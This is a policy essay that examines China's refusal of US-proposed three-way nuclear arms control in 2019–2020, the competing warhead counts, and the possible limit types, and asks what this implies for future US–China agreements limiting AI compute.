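# China's Refusal of Three-Way Nuclear Arms Control and What It Suggests About AI Limits Between Unequal Powers

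## The treaty, the arsenals and the question about AI

In 2019 and 2020 the United States pressed China to join it and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons. China refused, pointing out that its arsenal was a small fraction of either of theirs. Some writers on AI policy now use that refusal to predict what China would do if it and the United States ever negotiate limits on advanced AI. China will probably enter such talks with much less computing power, and these writers expect it to again refuse limits that would keep it from catching up. How reliable this prediction is depends on what the existing treaty limited, how warheads are counted, what China says its weapons are for, and how similar computer chips are to warheads.

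### What New START limited

The American proposal grew out of New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in April 2010 and that took effect on 5 February 2011. The treaty covered strategic weapons, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) lists three limits, identical for both countries: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but the limit on launchers left each country with few spare launchers for bringing those missiles into service quickly.

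For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads actually on board. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs or cruise missiles it could carry. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators had to choose an arbitrary number. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has a great many.

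For verification, or checking that the other side was keeping the agreement, each country used its own satellites. Each also gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and serial numbers. Each country updated the warhead totals every six months and sent notice when it moved a weapon from one site to another. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten at working missile, submarine and bomber bases and eight at places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges.

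Inspectors spot-checked the number of warheads on missiles. When a team reached a missile base, its hosts told it how many warheads each missile there carried, and the team picked one missile to inspect. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them. The inspectors then compared their count with the number they had been given. Nobody ever counted the whole force. The Congressional Research Service explains that the spot checks were meant to deter cheating, because a country that put extra warheads on a missile could never be sure that inspectors would not choose it.

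New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, after ten years, and could be extended by up to five more. After the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in August 2019, New START was the only agreement still constraining the two largest arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that a senior State Department official told reporters in March 2020 that extending it would take "nothing more than an exchange of diplomatic notes". But the same official said the administration was weighing whether an extension would help or hinder its efforts to limit Russian weapons the treaty didn't cover and to bring China into arms control.

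So the expiry date became the timetable for the approach to China. President Trump told his staff in April 2019 to prepare proposals that included China, which left 22 months. New START itself had taken about a year to negotiate, but its drafters had 15 years of practice under an earlier treaty to build on, and that earlier treaty took much of the 1980s. China had never accepted a limit of this kind at all. (The United States and Russia did extend New START, two days before the deadline, and it expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.)

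### Three ways to count an arsenal

Much confusion about who is how far behind comes from mixing up three numbers. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or ready at bomber bases. The stockpile is every warhead in military custody, deployed or in reserve. The total inventory adds retired warheads, still more or less intact, that are waiting for someone to take them apart. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a set of estimates since updated for 2026, give these figures:

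| | Deployed | Reserve | Stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |

The Russian and American deployed figures are above 1,550, but this doesn't indicate cheating. Kristensen and colleagues count the actual weapons at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted one per bomber, and the American figure also includes about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. All of these figures are estimates, and China publishes almost no data on which to base them.

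The size of China's disadvantage in 2019 depends on which warheads are counted. The Arms Control Association put China's arsenal at about 290 warheads, against total inventories of roughly 6,185 for the United States and 6,490 for Russia, a gap of more than twenty to one. Without retired warheads, the American lead was about thirteen to one. Under New START's counting rules, China would have been behind both countries by about seventy to one. China was thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles, so its missiles would have counted as carrying zero, and its 20 nuclear-capable bombers would have counted as 20 warheads. The United States had last reported 1,365 warheads under the treaty, and Russia 1,461.

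Even specialists mixed up total stockpiles and deployed warheads. Thomas Countryman, who chaired the Arms Control Association's board, told a congressional subcommittee in July 2019 that holding China to New START's limits would mean either approving a fivefold increase in its stockpile or cutting American and Russian deployments to China's level. The dilemma was real, but "fivefold" compares all of China's warheads with a limit that applied only to deployed ones. Under the treaty's counting rules, China could have gone from 20 deployed warheads to 1,550.

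### What China says its weapons are for

China has long pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and never to use them against countries that have none, a policy known as no first use. It also professes what outsiders call minimum deterrence, keeping only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. In its July 2019 defence white paper, the current statement of its position when it turned down the talks, China described its arsenal as being "at the minimum level required for national security". It also denied joining any nuclear arms race. The Federation of American Scientists (2019), in *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*, found that the passage largely repeated the 2015 version. China's State Council Information Office (2025) used the same phrase in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*.

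The phrase contains no number. How many weapons are enough depends on how many would survive a first strike and then get past the attacker's defences. A country can therefore hold to minimum deterrence and still build more, if its opponents get better at finding missiles or shooting them down. American missile defences have worried China for years, and its 2010 defence white paper called such programmes harmful to stability. The 2025 paper lists survivability, early warning and the ability to penetrate defences among the things China is improving.

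The policy also makes having a smaller arsenal less alarming than the ratios suggest, because a state that plans only to retaliate does not need to match anyone. It needs its adversary to doubt that a first strike would destroy its weapons, and for a small force that depends partly on concealment. A New START-style database giving the location of every missile would therefore weaken China's deterrent more than that of a country with a thousand warheads to spare. China says that transparency should be voluntary, and that openness about intentions matters more in practice than openness about forces.

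China holds that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts, and that the other nuclear states should join "when conditions are ripe". It said much the same in 2010, long before anyone in Washington proposed three-way talks.

Other governments have to judge these declarations against what China does. One practice that has fitted them well is keeping warheads in storage. Stored warheads cannot be launched at a moment's notice, which suits a force that never means to strike first. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think that China still stores the vast majority of its warheads, though it may now keep up to 34 with operational forces.

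### Why AI limits usually mean limits on compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the procedures by which a system learns from the data).

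Of the three, compute most resembles a missile. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control it. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Governments can prevent someone from getting chips. The number of chips can be measured and reported. And a handful of companies control key steps in making them. Algorithms have none of these properties, because they are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate and that inspectors cannot count.

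*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes total compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a job, from processing speed, the number a set of chips can perform each second. A compute limit can cap the total, which restricts what a developer does, or the speed, which restricts what it owns. A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses both measures. It bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations and defines a covered cluster as any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

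Verifying limits on AI would resemble inspections under New START. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international teams visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count it, and all training happens in audited clusters.

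The resemblance is limited because a warhead has one use, while the same chip can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore also have to learn what the chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a cheat who develops banned methods on a small hidden cluster and then needs a big, monitored one to train at scale. Inspectors might catch the cheat at that stage by reviewing the training for unfamiliar techniques, but this is much more delicate work than counting. And as algorithms improve, developers get more capability out of the same chips, so a ceiling on compute only loosely limits what AI can do.

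Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and call the count-and-cap approach a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology that rests on an industrial base. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument. Their objection concerns whether such limits could work, which is a separate question from how a government would respond if offered one.

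### The inference in three steps

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the connection between the two fields outright. McGuire worked on US–Russian arms control at the State Department in Trump's first term and later led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. Writing before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, McGuire argued that China's attitude to AI talks is of a piece with its long refusal of arms control, that it would regard any limit on its AI as arms control, and that it is very unlikely to accept one that keeps it from closing the gap. Reduced to its skeleton, the inference runs:

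1. China refused nuclear limits because it was behind.
2. A lagging party in AI, meaning the side with less of whatever the agreement would limit, is in the same position.
3. So the lagging party in AI would refuse limits too.

Each line could be wrong even if the others are right. China was plainly behind in warheads, but it may have refused for another reason, such as the secrecy its small force depends on, American missile defences, or a suspicion that Washington wanted an excuse to let New START expire. McGuire suggests two other possible reasons: a military tradition of seeing arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and China's lack of any experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The diplomatic record helps in judging between these explanations because it shows what the United States offered and what conditions China attached to its refusal. China's later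 conduct helps too, because if being behind was the reason, its position should soften as its arsenal grows.

Some obvious differences count against the claim that the two positions are alike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes three from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: governments built nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, nuclear weapons are physical while AI is digital, and AI changes much faster. I expect a fourth difference to matter more than any of these. A few hundred warheads can be enough to deter a country that has thousands, but nobody has shown that a modest amount of compute gives its owner comparable safety. Measurements of the AI gap also bear on the comparison, as does formal theory about what a party that is behind stands to gain or lose from a limit.

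Dodge and Hochberg start from the same fact, that China is behind in AI, but predict that China will want AI arms control rather than refuse it, because it would gain from slowing everyone else while it speeds up and, they think, cheats. McGuire does not expect China to refuse in all circumstances either, and thinks it would probably want talks that put even modest constraints on the United States if the American lead became wide and kept growing.

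A government's response to a proposed limit depends heavily on the type of limit. If the leading party has 100 units of something and the lagging party has 10, a freeze holds them at those levels. An equal ceiling, the type New START set, gives both parties the same maximum. A ceiling of 100 would let the lagging party grow tenfold while the leader stayed where it was, whereas a ceiling of 10 would require the leader to scrap nine-tenths of its units. A ratio limit sets different maximums in a fixed proportion, such as 50 and 10. A government might reject the freeze but gladly sign the equal ceiling. The history of other weaker powers that received unequal offers can show how often they signed and on what terms, and theory can suggest why. The most direct evidence is China's own response to AI talks and to calls for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI so that safety work can keep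 up.

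## What the United States proposed in 2019 and 2020, and what China answered

The United States first approached China publicly on 4 April 2019, when President Trump, sitting beside the Chinese vice-premier Liu He at the White House, said that the United States, Russia and China were all spending hundreds of billions of dollars on weapons and would do better to stop. Three weeks later a senior White House official told reporters that Trump wanted arms control to include both Russia and China and to cover "all the weapons, all the warheads, all the missiles", according to Reif and Taheran's *U.S. Seeks Broader Nuclear Arms Pact* (2019). The Washington Post, in an article carried by CSIS's *Nuclear Policy News* (2019), reported that the plan was for China to join a pact "limiting or verifying its capabilities for the first time". Officials did not say whether they wanted to limit China's arsenal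 or only to verify its size, which are very different requests.

On 3 May 2019, Trump said he had already spoken to China and "they very much would like to be a part of that deal". Three days later, China's foreign ministry said it would not take part in three-way disarmament talks. *Trump Arms Control Plans Draw Criticism* (Reif and Taheran, 2019) notes that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo conceded the same day that a deal of this scope might be "too ambitious". At a Senate hearing on 15 May, a senator asked the Pentagon official David Trachtenberg why China would want to negotiate when its arsenal was so much smaller. Trachtenberg said he could not "get into the mind of the Chinese leadership", but thought China should accept the responsibilities of a major power.

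China's fullest early answer came on 6 August 2019 from Fu Cong, who ran the arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the ministry's *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019), he told reporters that China had "no interest" in the talks. He said the "huge gap" between the arsenals made it neither reasonable nor fair to expect China to take part "at this stage". He also said the United States and Russia bore "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should keep cutting to create the conditions for others to join. When a reporter asked what those conditions were, Fu named none, but he said China would never aspire to the American or Russian level.

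The administration proposed a smaller step in December 2019, when the State Department official Christopher Ford invited China to a two-way dialogue on strategic security. According to Reif and Bugos, China had not replied by March 2020, although a ministry spokesman said that month that China was "always open to bilateral exchange" on the subject. Trump meanwhile promised a "bold new trilateral arms control initiative", but nobody published one.

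### The American case

In April 2020 Trump appointed Marshall Billingslea, who had spent three years running financial pressure campaigns at the Treasury, as special envoy for arms control. On 21 May Billingslea set out the American position in an interview with Tim Morrison, a former Trump adviser, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank (*Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, transcript, Morrison, 2020). He said the next agreement had to include all three countries and all their nuclear weapons, with stronger verification than New START's.

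Much of the US case rested on the growth of China's arsenal. A year earlier the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, had told a Hudson Institute audience that China would probably "at least double" its stockpile within a decade. Billingslea added that China would soon be able to deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, and that President Xi Jinping wanted a first-tier military by 2050. He also pointed out that the editor of the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, had just called for 1,000 warheads. He concluded from this that China had given up on a minimal deterrent and wanted "a form of nuclear parity" with the United States and Russia.

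Some of this was weak. Fu later dismissed the editor's article as one journalist's opinion, and in September 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's warheads in the low 200s, so doubling them would have meant only about 400. Frank Rose, a former assistant secretary of state under President Obama, agreed that China belonged in arms control. But at a webinar on 22 October 2020 (transcript in the Brookings Institution's *Arms Control and Strategic Stability*, 2020), he argued that growth on this scale fitted a country that wanted its forces to survive an attack and get through American missile defences. The administration was right about the growth itself, and if anything too cautious, since China's stockpile reached about 600 within five years.

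Billingslea also complained of a "great wall of secrecy". The Washington Times (2020) reported that American intelligence estimates of China's arsenal ranged from around 200 warheads to as many as 1,000. The secrecy complaint was probably the strongest part of the American case. A government that cannot tell whether its rival has 200 warheads or 1,000 has to plan for the larger number, which may frighten the rival into building more.

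The legal argument came from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992. Its Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. In October 2020, according to China Brief's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020), Billingslea said that China was "perilously close to violating" this duty. The article applies to China, however small its arsenal, but it applies equally to the United States and doesn't specify who must join which talks or who must cut first. Fu replied that China already took part in disarmament work at the United Nations and in regular meetings of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). This was only a partial answer, because none of that work had limited anyone's warheads.

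When Morrison asked what China would get in return, Billingslea replied that he was "less interested in what China wants" than in what it needed to do. He did offer recognition, saying that China would show it was a great power by negotiating with the United States and Russia. Months later, Fu answered that China did not aspire to become a superpower, "least of all, in the nuclear field". Fu said China would insist on raising missile defence in any two-way talks. Billingslea was willing to discuss missile defence but foresaw no limits on it, because Trump had publicly ruled them out. Rose told the Brookings audience that China would not join "out of the goodness of its heart" and that Washington had yet to work out what it would trade.

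### The empty chairs in Vienna

On 8 June 2020 Billingslea invited China to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna two weeks later. China declined the next day. When the talks opened on 22 June, the American delegation had put Chinese flags in front of empty seats, and Billingslea tweeted a photograph with the words "China is a no-show". *No Progress Toward Extending New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) records China's replies. Fu called the scene odd, wished the two countries luck in extending the treaty and asked, "Wonder how LOW you can go?" The next day a ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called the display unserious and pointed out that the Americans had got the flag's design wrong.

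After the session, Billingslea said that the United States would consider extending New START only if there was progress towards a new agreement that had strong verification, covered all warheads and involved China. Reif and Bugos noted that the administration had still not made a concrete proposal setting out what it wanted from China or what it would concede. Russia's ambassador in Washington said that Russia would not force its "Chinese friends" to join, and that if China did join, Britain and France should too.

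On 8 July Fu told reporters that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to "come down to the Chinese level" (Associated Press, 2020). He added, "But actually, we know that's not going to happen." *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'* (Zhou, 2020) reports that Fu cited think-tank estimates of 5,800 American warheads, about 20 times China's total. He called the invitation a ploy that would let the United States leave New START and seek military superiority without constraint. He also said that China was prepared to discuss strategic stability and ways to reduce nuclear risks among the five recognised nuclear powers.

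The State Department chose to treat Fu's statement as an acceptance. On 9 July its spokeswoman welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations" and said that Billingslea would invite Chinese officials to Vienna. Zhao Lijian replied that the American statement reminded him of a Chinese phrase for a bright person who plays dumb, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020* (2020). He then said that if the United States "drastically" reduced its stockpile, that would create the conditions for other nuclear states to join. This was looser than Fu's demand for equality, because Zhao did not say how large the cuts had to be. No Chinese official settled which condition Washington would have to meet.

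### October 2020 and the extension

China's tone hardened in the autumn. On 12 October its deputy representative at the United Nations, Geng Shuang, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible" to expect China to join, given the gap between the arsenals. He called the American proposal "a trick" that would give Washington an excuse for shirking its own duty to disarm and seeking absolute military supremacy. Geng said China would "never participate in such a negotiation" and would not accept "coercion or blackmail".

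Three days later Fu took a less absolute position in a long interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). He said there was no "fair and equitable basis" for China to join, but that it would be happy to do so if the United States committed to reducing its arsenal to a comparable level. He did not expect to see that happen, "maybe not in my lifetime". He also said China was open to talks with the United States on strategic stability, risk reduction, no first use and missile defence, so long as they rested on equality and mutual respect. The "never" in Geng's speech is therefore best read as a refusal of the three-way talks Washington had proposed, not of all negotiations.

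By then the United States and Russia were bargaining without China. Russia offered to extend New START for a year. The United States refused unless both countries also froze their total numbers of warheads, including the stored and shorter-range weapons that the treaty did not cover. By 22 October Russia had accepted a freeze, but the two governments had not agreed how to verify it. The administration still described the proposed deal as a first step towards an agreement that would include China.

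The United States and Russia never completed the deal. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, and on 3 February the two governments extended New START for the full five years, without a warhead freeze or a role for China.

China was not alone in suspecting that the invitation was a ploy. Thomas Countryman, a former acting under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress that demanding China's participation looked to him and many others like a "poison pill" for New START. In his testimony, *Russia, China, Arms Control, and the Value of New START* (Countryman, 2019), he noted that John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, was hostile to the treaty. Rose added that the Chinese seemed to have learned of the proposal from the Washington Post and not from the State Department, which was an odd way to seek their agreement. Beijing had good reason to be suspicious in 2019,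 but it had less by October 2020, because Bolton had left office in September 2019 and the administration was now offering to keep the treaty in force without China. It looks as though some officials wanted to end the treaty and others wanted to use its expiry as leverage.

### How far behind China was

Fu's "20 times" compares total inventories, including retired warheads. At the Brookings webinar, Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, cited that year's Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook, which listed 5,800 American warheads and 320 Chinese, a ratio of about 18 to one. The United States later declassified its stockpile figure for September 2020, which was 3,750 warheads. The 2019 count is the most convenient comparison for deployed warheads under New START's rules.

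| What one counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inventory, 2020 | 5,800 | 320 | 18 to 1 |
| Stockpile, 2020 | 3,750 | 320 | 12 to 1 |
| Deployed, New START rules, 2019 | 1,365 | 20 | 68 to 1 |

Chinese officials used a measure that made the gap look 50 percent larger than the stockpile figures did. Counting by the treaty's rules would have made it look far larger still, but then they would have had to discuss how many warheads China kept on its missiles, and Fu would not confirm any figure.

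The American lead depends as much on the estimate of China's arsenal as on the choice of measure. Using the Pentagon's estimate, in the low 200s, raises the stockpile ratio to about 18 to one. Kommersant's interviewer asked Fu about Billingslea's remark that China might already have 1,000 warheads, which would make the ratio less than four to one. Fu said he did not know where that number came from and hoped that Billingslea had read the Pentagon's report.

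Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who once directed arms control research at a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, thought that the counting rules were themselves a reason for China to stay out. China had no weapons of the kind that New START limited, he told the Brookings audience, so its number was zero, and "you cannot ask China to reduce from zero". (Li left out the 20 bombers.)

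Although Li criticized the American proposal, he had said in an earlier interview with the Arms Control Association that China should consider joining a new agreement if it counted total arsenals, because such a treaty would show the commitment to disarmament that China expected from the two largest powers. Billingslea, the proposal's chief advocate, also wanted to count every warhead, mainly to include Russia's thousands of shorter-range weapons. But China kept nearly all its warheads in storage, so inspectors checking the count would have had to enter the sites it most wanted to hide.

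### Three possible limits

Because Washington never published a proposal, one has to work out what different limits would have done to an arsenal of 320.

Under an equal ceiling at New START's level, each country could have deployed 1,550 warheads. To reach that number, China would have had to put all 320 of its warheads on missiles or bombers and build another 1,230. Countryman's "five-fold increase" was right in that sense. The United States and Russia were already below the ceiling and would have cut nothing. Washington also wanted to count every warhead, which implied a ceiling on whole stockpiles. An equal ceiling of that kind, set at the American level, would have let China's stockpile grow nearly twelvefold. The administration's main complaint was Chinese growth, so it can hardly have wanted this.

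A freeze would have held China at 320 warheads and the United States at 3,750. It would have required almost no sacrifice from the United States, which by Billingslea's own account was modernising its weapons "without significantly increasing" their number. American intelligence expected China to double its stockpile, which would have cut the American lead from twelve to one to about six to one, and a freeze would have prevented that. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, suggested a gentler version in which China would freeze its arsenal only for as long as the United States and Russia kept reducing theirs, so that the gap would narrow without a Chinese buildup.

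A cut to China's level would have required the United States to give up 91 percent of its stockpile. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, put the necessary reductions at 65 to 75 percent of the deployed warheads that New START allowed, or at least 90 percent of all warheads. Under the treaty's rules, China had at most 20 warheads, so Fu's offer would have required an even deeper cut, with the United States taking practically all its warheads off its missiles. Countryman thought that a cut to about 300 warheads would make everyone much safer but was "not currently achievable" for political and security reasons. The administration had no interest in such a cut. Billingslea warned Congress that even trimming the modernisation programme during negotiations would give Moscow or Beijing the initiative.

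Of the three, the freeze comes closest to what American officials said they wanted. Billingslea rejected the idea that China should be free to build up to American and Russian levels before it negotiated. He wanted an agreement right away, "precisely to prevent a full-blown arms race". He said China had to "reverse its destabilizing nuclear buildup" and that the countries building up "just need to stop". When the administration finally proposed a specific limit to Russia in October 2020, it was a freeze on all warheads. None of this amounts to an offer to China, because Billingslea never gave a number for its forces. The vague wording of April 2019 would even have allowed a pact that verified those forces without limiting them. But a Chinese official who listened to these speeches would reasonably have expected a limit at or near 320 warheads.

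The episode is therefore a better precedent for AI limits that freeze each country at its current level than for equal limits that leave the weaker country room to grow. China declined to join talks that seemed to be heading for a freeze. The United States never offered it an equal ceiling with room to grow, so the episode doesn't show how China would have responded to one.

### The argument that no official made

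Analysts commonly say China refused because a cap would have locked in its inferiority. *China Brief*, a publication of the Jamestown Foundation, predicted in 2020 that China would resist any limits until its forces reached or neared parity with those of the United States and Russia. Given the numbers in the freeze, this is a sensible reason for a country in China's position to refuse.

Chinese officials did not make this argument in Fu's August 2019 briefing, his Kommersant interview, the reported passages of Geng's speech, or Zhao's replies. The closest statement is in Liu (2020), *外交部军控司司长傅聪:现阶段要求中方参与美俄核裁军谈判不现实*, a Chinese-language account of the July briefing. According to Liu, the United States knew how large the gap was and was still doing all it could to widen it, with plans to spend about $494 billion on its nuclear forces between 2019 and 2029. That complaint is about American building,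 not a limit on Chinese building. Geng likewise accused Washington of wanting to free itself from limits.

When Kommersant asked whether America's habit of leaving treaties had influenced China's decision, Fu treated the withdrawals as a secondary reason. He said China had refused "because of the huge disparity in the size of the nuclear arsenals", and that the withdrawals had also damaged American credibility. So China did say that it refused because it was behind, but it meant that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. Taken at face value, that objection would disappear once those countries had cut far enough, even if China never built another warhead, whereas the fear of a lock-in would disappear only once China had caught up.

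The officials' silence is weak evidence of whether China's leaders feared a lock-in. A government that says it wants only a minimum deterrent, and will never aspire to American levels, cannot easily complain that a treaty would stop it from reaching them, so its diplomats would have talked about fairness even if its leaders had that fear. Yao came closer to the unspoken argument at the Brookings discussion, where neither she nor Li spoke for the government. When the subject turned to anti-satellite weapons, she said that without a capability of your own, you sometimes cannot persuade others to come to the table, which was "very sad" but a fact. Yao was retired and was not talking about warheads, but her reasoning applies easily to them and favors building first and negotiating later. Li suggested that China should formally promise not to seek nuclear parity, which would make no sense for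 a country that was secretly waiting to reach it.

Fu also argued that China had to keep a "certain degree of ambiguity" about its numbers because its force was so small, it had promised never to strike first, and American missile defences were spreading. This concern was separate from catching up, and a country that held it would object to both a freeze and the generous ceiling of 1,550, since either would come with declarations and inspections. Not every Chinese specialist accepted the argument. Wu Riqiang, an arms control scholar, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China's secrecy came from its political and cultural traditions, not from security concerns, and that China could become much more open without endangering itself. Wu (2019) also wanted future reductions to cover all types of warhead, under new counting rules. In February 2020 the Chinese analyst Tong Zhao departed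 from the official refusal in "The Case for China's Participation in Trilateral Arms Control", an essay in *Trilateral Arms Control?* (Santoro, Arbatov and Zhao 2020).

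## What China did after refusing, 2021 to 2026

By the end of 2020, Chinese officials had given several reasons for staying out of the talks, and outsiders had suggested others. China's behaviour since then helps show which reasons mattered, because many of the conditions that might have influenced its decision have changed. China's arsenal has roughly doubled, the US presidency has changed parties twice, and New START has expired.

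### Four explanations and what each predicts

The prediction about AI assumes that China meant to catch up before accepting limits. A government with that plan would build quickly, reject any limit that took effect before it had finished, and become more willing to negotiate as the gap closed. If catching up means parity, China would be expected to keep building until it has thousands of warheads, but if it wants only enough to be sure of retaliating, it might stop far short of American numbers and accept a limit there.

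Another explanation is that China refused because secrecy protected its small force. If so, China would reject declarations and inspections but talk freely about subjects that revealed nothing about its weapons. It should also become more open as its arsenal grows, since a country with 600 warheads can safely reveal more of them than a country with 300.

China may instead have distrusted American motives. Fu Cong and Geng Shuang argued in 2020 that Washington wanted an excuse to drop New START. If that was China's concern, President Biden's extension of the treaty in February 2021 should have removed it, and China should have become more willing to talk soon afterwards. If China distrusted the United States more broadly, its willingness to talk would rise and fall with relations between the two countries, regardless of the number of warheads.

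The last explanation is that China feared American missile defences and conventional weapons more than American nuclear warheads. Accurate conventional missiles might destroy many Chinese launchers, and interceptors might then shoot down the few missiles that survived. A treaty that counted only warheads would not limit either weapon, so a government with this worry would not much care whether the United States had 3,700 warheads or 2,700. It would build forces that could survive an attack and get through defences, and would insist on discussing missile defence.

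Two of these explanations, catching up and missile defence, predict a buildup, so China's buildup alone doesn't favour either of them. Its size, design and timing are more informative.

### How much the arsenal grew

The US Defense Department's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces put China's warheads in the low 200s in 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the later figures as more than 400 in the 2022 report, more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. China had been adding about 100 warheads a year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but the growth then slowed. The department's December 2025 report said that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, according to Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

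The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) started from a higher number than the Pentagon, counting 320 Chinese warheads in 2020. It estimated 500 for January 2024 and about 600 a year later, according to The Diplomat's *China's Growing Nuclear Buildup and the Global Nuclear Outlook* (2025), and 620 for January 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists also estimated about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025), and they now estimate 620. The Pentagon and SIPRI now agree on the total and differ mainly on the 2020 figure, so the arsenal roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024 by the Pentagon's estimates and nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025 by SIPRI's.

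That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kristensen and Korda produce the estimates for both SIPRI and the Federation. They find bases and launchers in satellite photographs and then assume how many warheads go with each type of missile. Their breakdown in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) shows how much the total depends on these assumptions. They assign 100 warheads to the DF-26, a medium-to-long-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because they assume that about a third of its 300 launchers have a nuclear role. They assign another 150 to missiles in new silos, but those missiles may not be there. Without those 150, the total would be 470.

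Kristensen and colleagues included the silo warheads largely because they could not otherwise reach the Pentagon's figure from public evidence. The Pentagon can use secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot check how it does so. Kristensen and colleagues warn that official and private reports build on one another's numbers, sometimes without readers knowing, which can create an echo chamber. They are still more confident in their estimate for China than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

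| What one counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, 2020 | 3,750 | 320 | 12 to 1 |
| Stockpile, 2026 | 3,700 | 620 | 6 to 1 |
| Deployed warheads, 2026 | 1,770 | 34 | 52 to 1 |
| Stockpile, 2030, on the Pentagon's projection and with no American change | 3,700 | 1,000 | under 4 to 1 |

China has therefore halved the gap in stockpiles but remains very far behind in deployed warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it does not yet have missiles for all of them. Whether China is the lagging party thus depends on what a treaty counts. Including its submarine tubes, it has about 550 long-range launchers, so an equal ceiling at New START's level of 800 launchers and bombers would leave it room for perhaps 250 more. A freeze on launchers might also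 suit it quite well.

### The silo fields

In 2021 several private research groups, including the Federation, reported finding three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. The fields are at Yumen (120 silos), Hami (110) and Yulin (90). China is also adding 30 silos for an older liquid-fuelled missile in mountains farther south. Together these are the largest expansion in the history of China's nuclear forces, according to Kristensen and colleagues. China has barely acknowledged the three fields, but has never denied that they exist. In December 2024 its defence ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that China's nuclear development was meant to "safeguard the country's strategic security", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*.

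Construction of the silos began in March 2020, three months before the American delegation set out Chinese flags in Vienna and four months before Fu made his conditional offer. A warhead freeze would not have prohibited building the silos, but it would have left most of them empty. Chinese leaders may have settled on a larger force even earlier. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, dates the decision on the buildup's scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. If that is right, Trump's invitation did not provoke the buildup, but accepting a freeze would have meant abandoning it.

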